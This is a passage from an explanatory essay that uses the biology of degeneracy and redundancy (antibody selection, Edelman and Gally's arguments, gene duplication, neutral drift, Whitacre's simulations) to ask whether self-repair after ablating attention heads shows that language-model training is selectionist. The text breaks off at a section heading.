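# Degeneracy and redundancy as evidence for selectionist explanations of trained neural networks

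## What do degeneracy, redundancy and selection mean?

Degeneracy and redundancy are two ways a system can keep working after losing a part. A redundant system has spare copies of the part, while a degenerate system has a different part that can do the same job. Biologists have used both terms for decades, and both now matter to the study of large language models because a model can often lose a part that was contributing to its answers and still answer correctly. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that selection inevitably produces degenerate systems. If they were right, degeneracy in a trained network might be evidence that its training works by selection.

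*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a recent case of this kind of recovery. Researchers disabled ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another in Pythia-410M, an open language model that is tiny by current standards. The contribution of the surviving retrieval heads shrank, as expected, but the net contribution of other heads, the backups, grew. A further group of heads normally lowers the score of words that the model is about to copy, and this suppression faded until almost none remained by the tenth removal. Both changes reduced the effect of the removals, but in quite different ways, since the backups contributed more while the suppressing heads merely interfered less.

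### Degeneracy and redundancy

In *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper about the immune system, Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues (2010) give a twin-engine boat as an example of redundancy and a boat with sails and oars as an example of degeneracy. If one engine fails, the other, built the same way, can bring the boat home. If the mast breaks, the crew can row. But oars and sails share no mechanism, and they suit different conditions. Oars work in a dead calm, while sails can take the boat across an ocean without exhausting the crew. Oars and sails also fail for different reasons, so whatever tears a sail is unlikely to break an oar, whereas a tank of bad fuel stops both engines at once.

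Cells have the same arrangement for breaking down glucose. One pathway, glycolysis, mainly yields energy, and another, the pentose phosphate pathway, mainly yields materials for building other molecules. Whitacre (2009), in *Degeneracy*, calls the two a classic example because each can substitute for the other if necessary, although their overall effects on the cell differ. Two identical copies of a gene, both making the same protein, would instead be redundant.

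Degeneracy means that structurally different parts can perform the same function in some conditions and different functions in others. Redundancy means that identical parts perform the same function. If an experimenter removes one part and another takes over its function, she has shown that the two parts overlap in function. To show that they are degenerate, she also has to find conditions in which they do different things, which is easy to forget. Everyday usage doesn't always separate the two terms, and even Tieri and colleagues describe degenerate parts as giving a system "redundant functionality".

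### Selection and instruction

The clearest example of the other distinction, between selection and instruction, comes from an old debate about antibodies, the blood proteins that attach to foreign substances (antigens). Early in the twentieth century, experimenters found that animals could make antibodies against almost any chemical, including synthetic ones their ancestors had never encountered. *The Quest for Antibodies and Other Acquired Immune Receptors* (De Lerma Barbaro, Balkhi and colleagues, 2025) recounts how this persuaded scientists that the body could not hold the information for every antibody in advance, so the antigen had to supply it. In 1930, Breinl and Haurowitz proposed that the antigen acts as a template while the cell assembles the antibody. Ten years later, Linus Pauling suggested that a protein with no fixed shape folds against the antigen and takes on a complementary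 shape.

These were instructive theories, and instructive learning in general is learning in which the environment's signal itself specifies how the system should change.

Jerne's *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation* (1955) proposed instead that the body is always making protein molecules in an enormous variety of shapes, and that a few will happen to fit any antigen that comes along. The antigen carries those molecules to cells that make more of them, but it does not shape them. Selectionist learning works in the same way. It keeps and amplifies some variants from a varied stock, called the repertoire, that existed before the variants were tested.

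Edelman, who had worked on antibodies, applied the idea to the brain. In *Neural Darwinism* (1993), he proposes that development leaves every brain with a "primary repertoire" of variant groups of neurons, and that experience then strengthens the connections of some groups and weakens those of others. In *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012) judge the theory to be selectionist but not truly Darwinian, because groups of neurons do not have offspring. Darwinian evolution needs units that multiply, pass on their traits and vary, while selectionist learning only requires that variants exist before they are tested.

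Fernando and colleagues make the idea precise with an equation from the theorist George Price. Let z be some trait of a variant, w the factor by which the process amplifies that variant, and W and Z the averages of w and z over the whole stock. Then

W × ΔZ = cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The first term on the right, the covariance, is the change from amplifying variants that already had more of the trait. The second term is the average change within the variants. Fernando and colleagues list "externally imposed instructed changes" among its possible causes.

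For example, suppose half of an animal's antibodies fit an antigen poorly (score 1) and half fit it well (score 3), for an average of 2. If the good ones triple in number and the poor ones stay as they are, the average rises to 2.5, and all of the rise comes from the first term of the equation. If instead every antibody refolds and its score rises by 0.5, with no change in numbers, the average also rises to 2.5, but all of the rise comes from the second term. Measuring only the final average would not distinguish the two cases.

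"Selection" can be used too broadly, though. Francis Crick complained, in a review that Fernando and colleagues quote, that if strengthening some connections counts as selection, then a "theory of synaptic selection" would describe almost every theory of neural networks. That seems right, because if selection only means that some weights grow while others shrink, every trained network is a product of selection. So it is only worth asking whether a network is a product of selection in the narrower sense, which requires a repertoire that exists before the test.

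### How gradient descent trains a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Nearly all modern networks, including language models, get their weights by gradient descent. The weights start at random values, and gradient descent then repeats the same few steps an enormous number of times.

First the network produces an output, which for a language model is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. The training program then computes an error, or loss, which is large if the model gave a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards from the loss through the whole calculation and find whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Finally, the training program moves each weight a little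 in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose, for example, that a network's output is the sum of its two weights, which start at 0.2 and 0.3, and that the right answer is 1. The output is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. The slope of the error with respect to each weight is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, so raising either weight would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to 0.3 and 0.4, the output rises to 0.7 and the squared error drops to 0.09.

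Credit assignment means working out how much each part of a system contributed to a result, and so how each part should change. Backpropagation does this for all the weights in a single backward pass. A selectionist procedure might instead generate a hundred random pairs of weights, measure the error of each pair, and keep the best few to build on. It would use the error only to rank the candidates, not to work out how to improve any of them. Gradient descent has one candidate and uses the gradient to set the direction and size of the change to each weight.

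That looks like instruction. Random initialization is probably the best basis for a selectionist reading. Before a large network sees any data, its thousands of components already differ by chance, and training may amplify the ones that happen to be useful.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's initial representation and the output of every layer so far. Layers read from the stream and add to it but cannot overwrite it, so a later component can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding the negative of it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some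 components do this.

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head assigns a weight to each position in the text so far, gathers information from those positions in proportion to their weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so removing one doesn't change the outputs of the others in that layer. Only later components can change their outputs in response.

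MLP layers process each token's stream separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron in such a layer as a pattern detector with a fixed vector attached. The more strongly the pattern is present, the more of that vector the neuron adds to the stream.

Normalization rescales the stream before each of these blocks processes it. In the common version, the model subtracts the mean of the numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. This ties every part to every other, because removing one part's output changes the standard deviation and therefore how much the other parts' outputs are scaled.

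The model multiplies the final stream by a matrix to get its logits, one score for each possible next token, and turns these scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too, and Ferrando and colleagues write them as one contribution from each attention head, one from each MLP layer and one from the initial representation. If the model uses normalization, this is exact only if the scaling factor stays fixed. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a particular head added to the score of the right answer.

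### Removing a part

Ablation means replacing the output of part of a trained network with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input, and seeing what changes. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted text, used a variant that made attention heads attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones, so the heads still moved information, but not selectively. The study did this to four, six or all eight heads of a layer at a time. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each ablation as a dose because zero and the average can move a part's output away from its normal values by very different amounts, sometimes far outside its usual range.

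In an invented example, the right answer has a logit of 2, made up of +2 from head A, +1 from an MLP layer, and −1 from a later head C that opposes A. If we ablate A and hold everything else fixed, the logit falls to 0, so A's direct effect is 2. If the later components are allowed to change, C contributes 0 instead of −1 because A's output is no longer there to oppose, and another head, D, adds 0.2 that it did not add before. The logit is then 1.2, so the total effect of the ablation is only 0.8. The later changes restore 1.2 of the 2 lost, which is self-repair of 60%, and 1 of that 1.2 comes from C no longer lowering the logit.

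### How a mechanism works and how it came to exist

Self-repair is a property of a finished network. Using it as evidence of selection, which is a claim about the network's history, requires a separate argument.

In the antibody dispute, for example, studying the fit between antibodies and antigens more closely would not have settled the matter, because both sides agreed on the fit and could explain it. According to De Lerma Barbaro and colleagues, the template theories struggled to explain how fast antibody levels climb, the immune system's memory, and its tolerance of the body's own tissues. Then in 1958 Nossal and Lederberg found evidence that each clone of antibody-producing cells makes only one kind of antibody, as selection among cells would require.

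A part may also exist for some reason other than its present use. Tieri and colleagues link degeneracy to what Stephen Jay Gould called exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one use, or for none, later takes on another. Backup heads could well be exaptations. Unless training included dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network, no head was ever missing during training, so it is hard to see how training could have shaped one head specifically to replace another.

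Some philosophers tie the two questions together more closely by holding that what a part is for depends on which of its past effects got it kept. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, relay an argument by Mollo and Millière that the internal states of language models have functions in this sense, because training is a form of selection through learning. This is selection in the loose sense. It requires that training stabilize whatever helps prediction, which gradient descent does, but it does not require a prior stock of variants, so one can accept the argument about function and still deny that training is selectionist.

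Even how the mechanism works now is unsettled. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* concludes that heads already oppose each other in the intact model, through a fixed coupling, and that earlier work mostly looked for components that compensate only after deleting something. If that holds widely, some apparent repair is a side effect of how the parts always interact, and it would be an overstatement to call it a backup system.

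Researchers who study neural networks are better placed to answer at least the historical question than immunologists were in the 1950s. Beckmann and Queloz point out that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate a language model's training history, which nobody can do with a brain.

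## Why did Edelman and Gally think selection must produce degeneracy?

Edelman shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in medicine for working out the structure of antibodies, then spent much of the rest of his career arguing that brains also work by selection. He had been writing about degeneracy for more than twenty years when he and Gally published *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* in 2001. They collected cases from the genetic code, metabolism, immunity and the brain, and concluded that degeneracy is "both necessary for, and an inevitable outcome of, natural selection".

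That sentence makes two claims, and they need different arguments. The first is that degeneracy must exist before selection can work, and the second is that selection produces degeneracy as it proceeds. A trained network could fit one claim without the other. Random initialization might supply overlapping parts, with training then removing most of the overlap, or training might create overlap that wasn't there at the start. Ablation studies mostly examine finished networks, so they bear more directly on the second claim.

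### Degeneracy as a prerequisite

The prerequisite argument is easiest to see in the immune system. Suppose that each antibody in a repertoire has the same small chance p of fitting a new antigen, and that each fits or fails independently of the others. The chance that a given antibody fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p)^N. So the chance that at least one fits is

1 − (1 − p)^N

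If p is one in a million, a repertoire of 100,000 antibodies has about a 10% chance of containing a fit. With a million antibodies the chance is about 63%, and with ten million it is over 99.99%. In an interview for Web of Stories, Edelman put the number of different antibody-producing cells at about a hundred billion, which would make a fit almost certain even if p were one in a billion.

Degeneracy doesn't appear in the formula, but a repertoire with good coverage will have it. In a repertoire of a million antibodies, an average of one fits each antigen, but the fits are spread unevenly, so some antigens have two or three and 37% have none. The only way to cover nearly every antigen by chance is to raise the average, and with ten million antibodies, an average of ten different ones fit each antigen. Ten million copies of one antibody have the same one-in-a-million chance of fitting a given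 antigen as a single copy, so redundancy doesn't improve coverage, however useful it is against breakdowns.

Edelman had already argued along these lines in *The Mindful Brain* (Edelman and Mountcastle, 1978). In a passage that the Wikiversity editor Jtwsaddress42 quotes from the book, he says that evolution and immunology both show "preexisting diversity" to be the basic requirement for adapting to an unknown future. But diversity is not quite the same as degeneracy, since a very diverse stock could still contain only one part for each job. *Non-local competition drives both rapid divergence and prolonged stasis*, a study of how species split, argues that diversity alone cannot explain how biological repertoires in general cope with novelty. It adds that overlap makes them reliable, because losing any one member has little effect on the whole.

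Edelman came to agree, or at least to put more weight on overlap. In *Consciousness*, Edelman and Tononi (2000) wrote that a selectional system without degeneracy would soon fail "no matter how rich its diversity". They argued that in the immune system too few antibodies would work, in the brain signals would have only one path to take, and in a species almost every mutation would be lethal.

In the immune system, overlap helps the body find a fit. It has a different role in evolution, where it keeps organisms alive while mutations accumulate. In *Complexity and language*, a 2005 interview, Edelman gives the genetic code as an example. DNA specifies proteins in three-letter words, 61 of which stand for only 20 amino acids, and changing the third letter often makes no difference. A protein of 100 amino acids needs about 300 letters, and Edelman estimates that roughly 3^100 different strings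 (a 48-digit number) would all specify the same protein. Many mutations are therefore harmless, and a population can carry a great deal of hidden variation.

"Necessary" is still too strong, I think most readers would say, once selection and reliable selection are kept apart.

Edelman's 1987 book *Neural Darwinism*, again as Jtwsaddress42 quotes it, sets three requirements for any theory of selection: a source of variants, an environment that tests them without having been sorted into categories beforehand, and a way of amplifying the variants that do better. Degeneracy is not one of them, and keeping the best few of a hundred random pairs of weights is selection even if no two of the pairs could do the same job. Selection does need degeneracy to work reliably against challenges that nobody foresaw. Most network training is less demanding, because the training program can keep testing on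 the same kind of data for as long as its owners will pay for it.

### Range and specificity

In the coverage formula, p measures how broadly each antibody binds, and broader binding is not always better. If every antibody fitted only one exact shape, p would be tiny and the body would need an impossibly large repertoire. Immunologists long believed that the receptors of T cells, another type of immune cell, were nearly this specific. Tieri and colleagues explain that they abandoned this view because having one receptor per antigen would have taken too much mass and energy and made the immune response too slow. An antibody that fitted everything would cover every antigen by itself, but it would also attack the body's own tissues.

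*Is the exquisite specificity of lymphocytes generated by thymic selection* works out the best compromise for T cells. The body destroys new T cells that recognize its own molecules. If there are S of these self targets, a clone of T cells escapes destruction with a probability of about e^(−pS), so a higher p makes each surviving clone more useful but leaves fewer survivors. To keep the chance of missing a foreign target down to P, the body has to start with about

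−ln(P) × e^(pS) / p

different clones. This number is smallest when p equals 1/S.

In an invented case with 100,000 self targets, a 10% chance of missing any one foreign target is tolerable because most pathogens carry several. At the best value of p, one in 100,000, the receptors overlap somewhat and the body needs about 630,000 clones. If the receptors are ten times narrower, it needs about 2.5 million. If they are ten times broader, they overlap far more and it needs about 500 million, because almost every clone now recognizes some part of the body and dies.

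An antibody can, however, fit many targets and still be specific. *Antibodies and cryptographic hash functions* defines an antibody's degeneracy as the number of targets it fits, and its specificity as how unlikely it is to fit an arbitrary target. If there were a trillion possible targets, an antibody that fitted a million of them would still have only a one-in-a-million chance of fitting an arbitrary one.

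This use of "degeneracy" describes one part with many functions, whereas the term usually describes many parts with one function. The two occur together. If each antibody fits many antigens, most antigens will be fitted by many antibodies. Two antibodies that fit the same antigen will also usually differ in which others they fit, so the antibodies are degenerate in the full sense.

### From antibodies to the brain

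*The Mindful Brain* grew out of papers that Edelman and Mountcastle prepared for a meeting in June 1977. A draft of Edelman's paper, kept in the biologist Sydney Brenner's archive, is titled *Group Degenerate Selection and Phasic Reentrant Signaling*. The published title omits "Degenerate", but Edelman still proposed in the essay that the brain contains "degenerate primary repertoires" of neuron groups, and that incoming signals select among them much as an antigen selects among antibodies.

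*Neural Darwinism* developed this into a full theory. The book calls a primary repertoire degenerate because it includes many non-identical groups, "each of which could respond more or less well to a particular input" (quoted in *Brains, computation, and selection*, Patton and Parisi's long and mostly critical 1989 review). Experience strengthens some of these groups, which make up a secondary repertoire. Edelman's evidence included experiments by Michael Merzenich and colleagues in which the map of the hand in a monkey's cortex changed after the monkey lost a finger.

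The theory needs a lot of variation that nobody designed, and Edelman pointed to the fine wiring of the brain, which differs greatly from one individual to the next. Patton and Parisi were not persuaded, because individuals also have different genes, so the differences between their brains might be entirely genetic. They did accept, because of other people's work, that genes don't fully determine the wiring. Identical twins would be a better comparison, since their genes are the same, and *Making up the Mind* (Sacks, 1993) reports that their brains already differ in fine circuitry at birth.

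Jean-Pierre Changeux, Philippe Courrège and Antoine Danchin connected selection in the brain with many-to-one solutions before Edelman did. In 1973 they published a mathematical theory in which a developing network starts with more connections than it will keep. Activity stabilizes some of these connections and the rest disappear. Changeux later described this, in *Synaptic Epigenesis and the Evolution of Higher Brain Functions*, as the way the environment affects the organization of a growing network. The theory implied that different experiences can leave different connections in place and still produce the same behaviour.

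Later work on real circuits fits that result. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes Eve Marder's research on the nerve circuit behind the pyloric rhythm, a stomach rhythm in crustaceans. Two computer models of the circuit have quite different ion channels and synapses but produce the same pattern of firing, and recordings from animals show the same thing.

In their 1973 result, Changeux, Courrège and Danchin compared whole networks, each of which might contain no spare parts, whereas Edelman's claim concerned overlapping groups within one brain. For artificial networks, the 1973 result corresponds to solution degeneracy, in which separately trained networks perform the same task with different weights or internal activity. Self-repair after an ablation depends on what a single network contains, so neither solution degeneracy nor self-repair implies the other.

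### Degeneracy as a by-product

Edelman and Gally's other argument is about what selection produces rather than what it needs. It rests on the premise that natural selection does not assign responsibility to particular genes. Whether an animal survives and breeds depends on thousands of genes acting together over a lifetime, and the outcome doesn't show which of them helped.

An invented example shows how overlap could survive under these conditions. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of some enzyme activity to stay healthy. Gene A supplies 10 units. Gene B has a different main job, but its protein also supplies 4 units as a side effect. An engineer might design out B's side effect as unnecessary, but an animal with 14 units does as well as one with 10, so natural selection doesn't remove it. If a mutation later cuts A's output to 7, the animal still has 11 units and stays healthy. A and B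 are degenerate for this function, although B didn't evolve as a backup for A.

Edelman and Tononi give walking as a real example. Selection for better walking is likely to modify connections in many parts of the brain, and between the brain and the muscles. Those connections also affect standing and jumping. Because selection acts on the animal at the end of this long chain of events, they think each function is unlikely to end up in its own separate set of parts. They conclude that degeneracy is "an unavoidable consequence" of selection.

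That explains well why overlap persists, but it doesn't justify calling overlap "unavoidable". Selection can remove a part without identifying it. If B's side effect used up a lot of energy, animals without it would leave more offspring, and the side effect would become rarer without anything identifying B as the cause. The argument therefore also has to assume that overlap does little harm and that parts affect several functions at once. Both are common in biology, but neither follows from the definition of selection. Geneticists have further objections, particularly about what keeps a spare gene from decaying.

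The premise about responsibility is also the part of the argument that matters most for neural networks. Edelman and Gally claim, in effect, that natural selection works without credit assignment, at least at the level of single parts in a single organism. Backpropagation assigns credit to every weight, so the premise may fail for networks trained by gradient descent.

### The evidence from knockouts

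If overlap is as common as Edelman and Gally believed, many genes should be dispensable. Their main evidence came from knockouts, experiments in which geneticists disable a gene and observe the effect on the organism. They reported that in some sets of experiments up to 30% of knockouts had little or no apparent effect. In yeast, fewer than half of more than 500 gene deletions slowed growth.

These figures are surprising because one would expect breaking a part of a working organism to do some damage. They also resemble the results of ablating language models.

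But a knockout can be harmless for several reasons. A degenerate gene or a redundant copy may have taken over the missing gene's role. Or the gene may have had no role to take over in the laboratory, where the yeast is warm and well fed. Edelman and Tononi add a similar caveat about brain damage, which they say may seem to have little effect "at least within a familiar environment".

To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could also knock out the suspected substitute. If losing either gene is harmless but losing both is fatal, each probably compensates for the loss of the other. Comparing their structures and testing them under other conditions would then show whether they were copies or degenerate parts. A count of harmless single knockouts can't distinguish these cases. It gives an upper limit on how much compensation follows the loss of a single gene, under the test conditions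 and for the effects the experimenters measured.

The knockouts also don't test the by-product argument, since they only show how much an organism can lose. Edelman and Gally explained the result by selection, which is reasonable for yeast and mice because everyone already agrees on other grounds that they evolved.

### From organisms to machines

Edelman and Gally contrasted selection with engineering. An engineer starts with a known problem, gives each part a job, and tries to keep the parts from interfering with each other. If a part is critical, the engineer adds a copy of it. The result is redundancy, which works well against failures the engineer expected and less well against others.

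In a passage from *Neural Darwinism* quoted by Patton and Parisi, Edelman had earlier written that variation like the brain's "would doom any equivalent parallel computer to produce meaningless output". By 2001 he and Gally allowed that complex machines might be degenerate, but they predicted that such machines "necessarily will be selective rather than instructive".

Edelman had some experience building selective machines. His program Darwin II, which Patton and Parisi describe, simulated two linked networks called Darwin and Wallace. One detected features of printed letters, such as lines and bends, and the other responded to how the parts of a letter joined up. Together they could, to a limited extent, sort letters into categories and generalize. Darwin II is evidence that a selective machine can work, but it gives no reason to think that an instructive machine can't be degenerate.

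Edelman and Gally's two arguments both conclude that any system produced by selection will be degenerate. The prediction about machines requires the converse, that a degenerate system was produced by selection. The converse does not follow from the original claim, just as "rain makes the street wet" does not imply that every wet street has had rain, since a street cleaner can wet it too.

Degeneracy is stronger evidence that a machine arose by selection the less often other processes produce it. Suppose the odds are even that a machine arose by selection or by an instructive process, and that selection always produces degeneracy. If instructive processes produce it only 5% of the time, finding degeneracy raises the probability of selection from 50% to about 95%. If they produce it 90% of the time, the probability rises to only about 53%. Edelman and Gally's arguments support the assumption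 that selection always produces degeneracy, but they barely constrain how often instructive processes do.

Edelman probably found the gap hard to see because he took instruction to mean something like programming. Patton and Parisi complain that *Neural Darwinism* never defines "instructionism", so they had to work out its meaning from the literature on immunology. Edelman's main target was the vision scientist David Marr, whom he accused of building models with categories assumed in advance. If the only alternative to selection is a programmer who gives every part its job, then degeneracy would be good evidence of selection, since programmers rarely write two different routines for the same job by accident.

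Gradient descent is a different alternative because, although it is instructive, no programmer decides what each attention head will do. Patton and Parisi pointed to a similar idea in 1989, citing work by Yaser Abu-Mostafa and Demetri Psaltis on "neural" computers that would form their own connections from training data, so that the programmer would not need to understand the problem mathematically. Before applying Edelman and Gally's prediction to such a machine, one would have to show that this kind of training does not produce overlapping parts on its own.

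## Does degeneracy show selection even in living things?

Even in living things, where selection should be easiest to infer from degeneracy, evolution can produce features that selection did not favour. Selection for the overlap is only one of several ways geneticists have found for overlapping parts to appear and persist.

### Why spare copies decay

Errors in copying DNA sometimes duplicate a whole gene, and it is puzzling that any of the spare copies last. Krakauer and Nowak (1999) explain in *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes* that while one copy works, a mutation that disables the other does no harm. Selection therefore doesn't remove the disabled copy, which can spread through the population by chance. A spare occasionally acquires a useful new function before it is disabled, but in a calculation they cite, most spares stop working even when selection for new functions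 is strong.

In 1997 Nowak, Boerlijst, Cooke and Maynard Smith worked out when two genes for the same job can both persist. If the genes are identical and mutate equally often, chance eventually silences one of them. If they differ only in how often they mutate, selection eliminates the one that mutates more. But as Krakauer and Nowak describe, both can persist if the gene that does the job less well also mutates less often.

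Both genes can also last if one has another function, like gene B in the earlier enzyme example. Selection keeps B for its main function, which also preserves its ability to cover for A. This works only if mutations destroy that ability less often than they destroy A.

Finally, a healthy gene can fail in a particular individual because something goes wrong during development, and then the spare is useful. Let u be the chance that a mutation ruins a given copy and d the chance that a working copy fails in development. If there are n copies and they fail independently, the last one matters only when the other n − 1 all fail, which has probability d^(n−1). Selection can maintain it only if that probability is greater than u, so

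n < 1 + ln(u) / ln(d)

If d is 1% and u is one in ten million, four copies can persist but a fifth can't.

Genes A and B are degenerate, and their overlap can last longer than the overlap between exact copies, which supports Edelman and Gally. But selection preserves B for the function the two genes don't share.

### Robustness without copies

If exact copies tend to decay, many harmless knockouts need another explanation. The biologist Andreas Wagner looked for one in yeast. *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* (de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues, 2003) reports that his work in 2000 and a later study showed that at least 40% of the yeast genes whose loss has very little effect have no duplicate. Wagner also found no sign that the most similar duplicates compensate for each other. By 2005 he had concluded that "distributed robustness", in which many different parts contribute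 to a function, is at least as important as spare copies.

Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, give an example from the worm *C. elegans*. Six of its cells can form the vulva, the organ through which it lays eggs, but normally only three do, in response to a chemical signal. Two genes that aren't copies of each other weaken this signal at different steps. One inhibits a protein that relays the signal, and the other helps break down the receptor that detects it. Losing either gene leaves the final pattern of cells normal, but losing both makes too many cells form vulval tissue.

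However, distributed robustness doesn't always involve a substitute. Félix and Wagner include feedback loops in which the end product of a chain of reactions inhibits the first enzyme. If a later enzyme weakens, less product is made, so the inhibition eases and production partly recovers, even though no other part has taken over the weakened enzyme's job. A harmless loss may therefore involve neither redundancy nor degeneracy.

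The evidence on copies is mixed. De Visser and colleagues cite a finding that knocking out a duplicated yeast gene is 20% more likely to have a weak effect than knocking out a single-copy gene. *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast* (Dean, Davis and colleagues, 2008) found a lot of redundancy among duplicates, even very old ones. But *Duplicated Genes May Reduce Resilience in Yeast* (Kwon) reports that some duplicates have come to depend on each other, so losing one disables both. Copies probably matter more than the theory of their decay suggests, but they can't explain why yeast survives the loss of so many genes that have no copy.

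### Selection for robustness, and robustness as a by-product

Robustness could have evolved because it is useful in itself. A gene that hides the effects of harmful mutations helps any descendants that carry such mutations. But new mutations are rare, so the benefit is small. De Visser and colleagues estimate it at roughly U, the mutation rate of whatever the gene protects, so selection can outweigh chance only in populations larger than about 1/U. If the gene protects a single other gene that mutates once in 100,000 births, the population would have to exceed about 100,000.

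The benefit is larger for a gene that protects many others. Heat-shock proteins, which help other proteins fold correctly, are the best-known candidates. Disrupting one of them, Hsp90, in fruit flies revealed the effects of previously hidden mutations.

But Hsp90 may have evolved to cope with heat, which makes proteins misfold, as mutations do. De Visser and colleagues report that the new mutations in one generation typically add only a thousandth to a hundredth as much variation to a trait as the environment does. Selection for surviving bad conditions is therefore likely to be much stronger than selection for surviving mutations, and protection against mutations could be a by-product of protection against those conditions.

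Robustness can also be a by-product without any part that provides protection. Suppose a metabolic pathway has ten enzymes in a row, and each resists the flow in inverse proportion to its activity, like resistors in a circuit. If each enzyme has a resistance of 1, the total is 10. Halving one enzyme's activity doubles its resistance and raises the total to 11, so the flow falls by only about 9%. The geneticist Sewall Wright used the same basic idea to explain dominance, in which one working copy of a gene is enough for a normal trait. Wright thought selection favoured greater flow through the pathway and produced robustness as a by-product.

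Larger networks can behave the same way. De Visser and colleagues describe computer models of the genes that divide a fly embryo into segments. The simplest working versions were robust, although nobody had selected for robustness. They add that later unpublished work found less robust networks that might have been evolutionary predecessors, so selection may have contributed. Félix and Wagner conclude that it is unclear whether robustness more often comes from selection or arises "for free" because there are so many ways to build the same trait.

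### Neutral drift

A system can become complicated without selection favouring the parts that make it so. Arlin Stoltzfus proposed this explicitly in 1999, under the name constructive neutral evolution.

Suppose protein A works alone, then happens to start sticking to protein B, with no benefit or harm. Later, a mutation damages A so that it works only when B holds it in shape. Selection would have removed this mutation before A stuck to B, but now the mutation is neutral and can spread through the population by chance. Once it has spread, losing B is harmful, so selection preserves B even though A works no better than it did alone. A further mutation could make A independent again, but far more mutations damage a protein than repair it, so the dependence usually deepens.

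This process might explain some of the interdependent duplicates that Kwon describes. A could originally work without B but in the end it can't, so the spare capacity is used up. A related process can leave some overlap. Krakauer and Nowak describe a proposal by Averof and Akam about genes with several regulatory switches. In a simple version, a gene has three switches, each activating it in a different part of the body. The gene duplicates, and then one copy loses its second switch and the other loses its third. Neither loss does harm, because the other copy still works in that part of the body. Afterwards each copy is essential in one part of the body, and both are active where the first switch operates.

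The two copies are now degenerate, since they differ in structure and overlap in only one of their functions. Selection never favoured the overlap, although it stopped either copy from losing a function that the other had already lost. The overlap won't last forever, because a mutation could harmlessly destroy the first switch in either copy, but this may take a long time if the switch is a short piece of DNA.

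Some biologists, including Eugene Koonin, argue that neutral explanations like these should be the default for complex features, so that anyone who claims a feature is advantageous has to demonstrate it. That seems a sensible rule for degeneracy too.

Drift can also make a population better at tolerating mutations, as van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen showed mathematically in 1999. For example, three equally fit genotypes might form a row, with each able to mutate in two ways. The middle genotype's mutations are both harmless, and one leads to each end. Each end genotype has one harmless mutation, which leads to the middle, and one lethal mutation.

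If a large population starts with a third of its members at each genotype, the middle rises to 41% and each end falls to 29%, because the middle gains mutants from both ends while each end gains them only from the middle. The chance that a random mutation is harmless therefore rises from 67% to 71%. In general, the average number of harmless mutations available to each individual settles at the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that shows which genotypes are one mutation apart. Here that is √2, or about 1.41 of the 2 possible mutations.

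Selection contributes by removing the lethal mutants, but it doesn't favour any of the three surviving genotypes over the others. The result also requires a population. A single lineage that discarded each lethal mutation and tried again would spend a third of its time at each genotype and gain no extra robustness. A neural network trained on its own is much like that single lineage, so this mechanism doesn't directly apply to it.

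### What degeneracy adds to redundancy

Even if degeneracy can arise without selection for it, it might still make later evolution easier. Whitacre and Axel Bender tested this by simulating systems with 16 genes and 8 traits. Each gene made one protein, which could divide 10 units of output between two traits, and four proteins could contribute to each trait. In the redundant systems, proteins came in groups that served the same two traits, while in the degenerate systems, proteins that overlapped shared only one trait. Both kinds of system started with the same total function and fitness.

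The program then disabled genes and let the remaining proteins move their output to whichever of their traits needed it. It counted a system as surviving if its fitness stayed within 5% of the original. After 300,000 search steps, the degenerate systems had survived about 660 different combinations of lost genes, and the redundant systems about 280. The program also found about 1,900 distinct new sets of trait values one mutation beyond the combinations that the degenerate systems could survive, but only about 90 for the redundant systems.

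Robustness alone doesn't explain the difference in new traits. When Whitacre added more genes than the systems needed, both kinds became more robust, but only the degenerate systems gained many more new traits. Elsewhere, Whitacre notes that other researchers had made simulated populations more tolerant of mutations and found little effect on their ability to evolve.

Degenerate systems can pass spare capacity along a chain. Suppose trait 1 loses a protein and the only spare output is at trait 4. A protein that serves traits 1 and 2 can shift its output to trait 1, one that serves traits 2 and 3 can then shift to trait 2, and one that serves traits 3 and 4 can shift to trait 3. In a redundant system, the spare output could be used only within its own group. Whitacre and Bender (2009), in *Networked buffering*, tested this by letting only proteins that overlapped directly with the lost ones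 respond. The degenerate systems then did no better than the redundant ones, and roughly half of their robustness had come from the longer chains.

These results support Edelman and Gally's view that degeneracy is useful to evolution. They don't show that evolution produces it, because Whitacre built the overlaps into the model and each simulated population had only one member. The new traits weren't improvements, since each new set of trait values left the system short of something it needed. The count therefore measures the variety available to evolution, some of which might be useful in a different environment.

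Natural selection also can't favour a gene now for an innovation that its distant descendants may need it for. Whitacre suggests two reasons that are more plausible for why degenerate genes persist. Robustness may be directly useful when conditions vary, or a degenerate gene may start out with no benefit but make mutations in several other genes harmless. Once one of those mutations has spread, the organism needs the degenerate gene, much as protein A came to depend on protein B.

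Whitacre also assigned the overlaps at random, and they still produced long chains of compensation. If that holds more generally, a system with enough versatile parts could be robust even if neither selection nor design had arranged them.

### One rhythm, many settings

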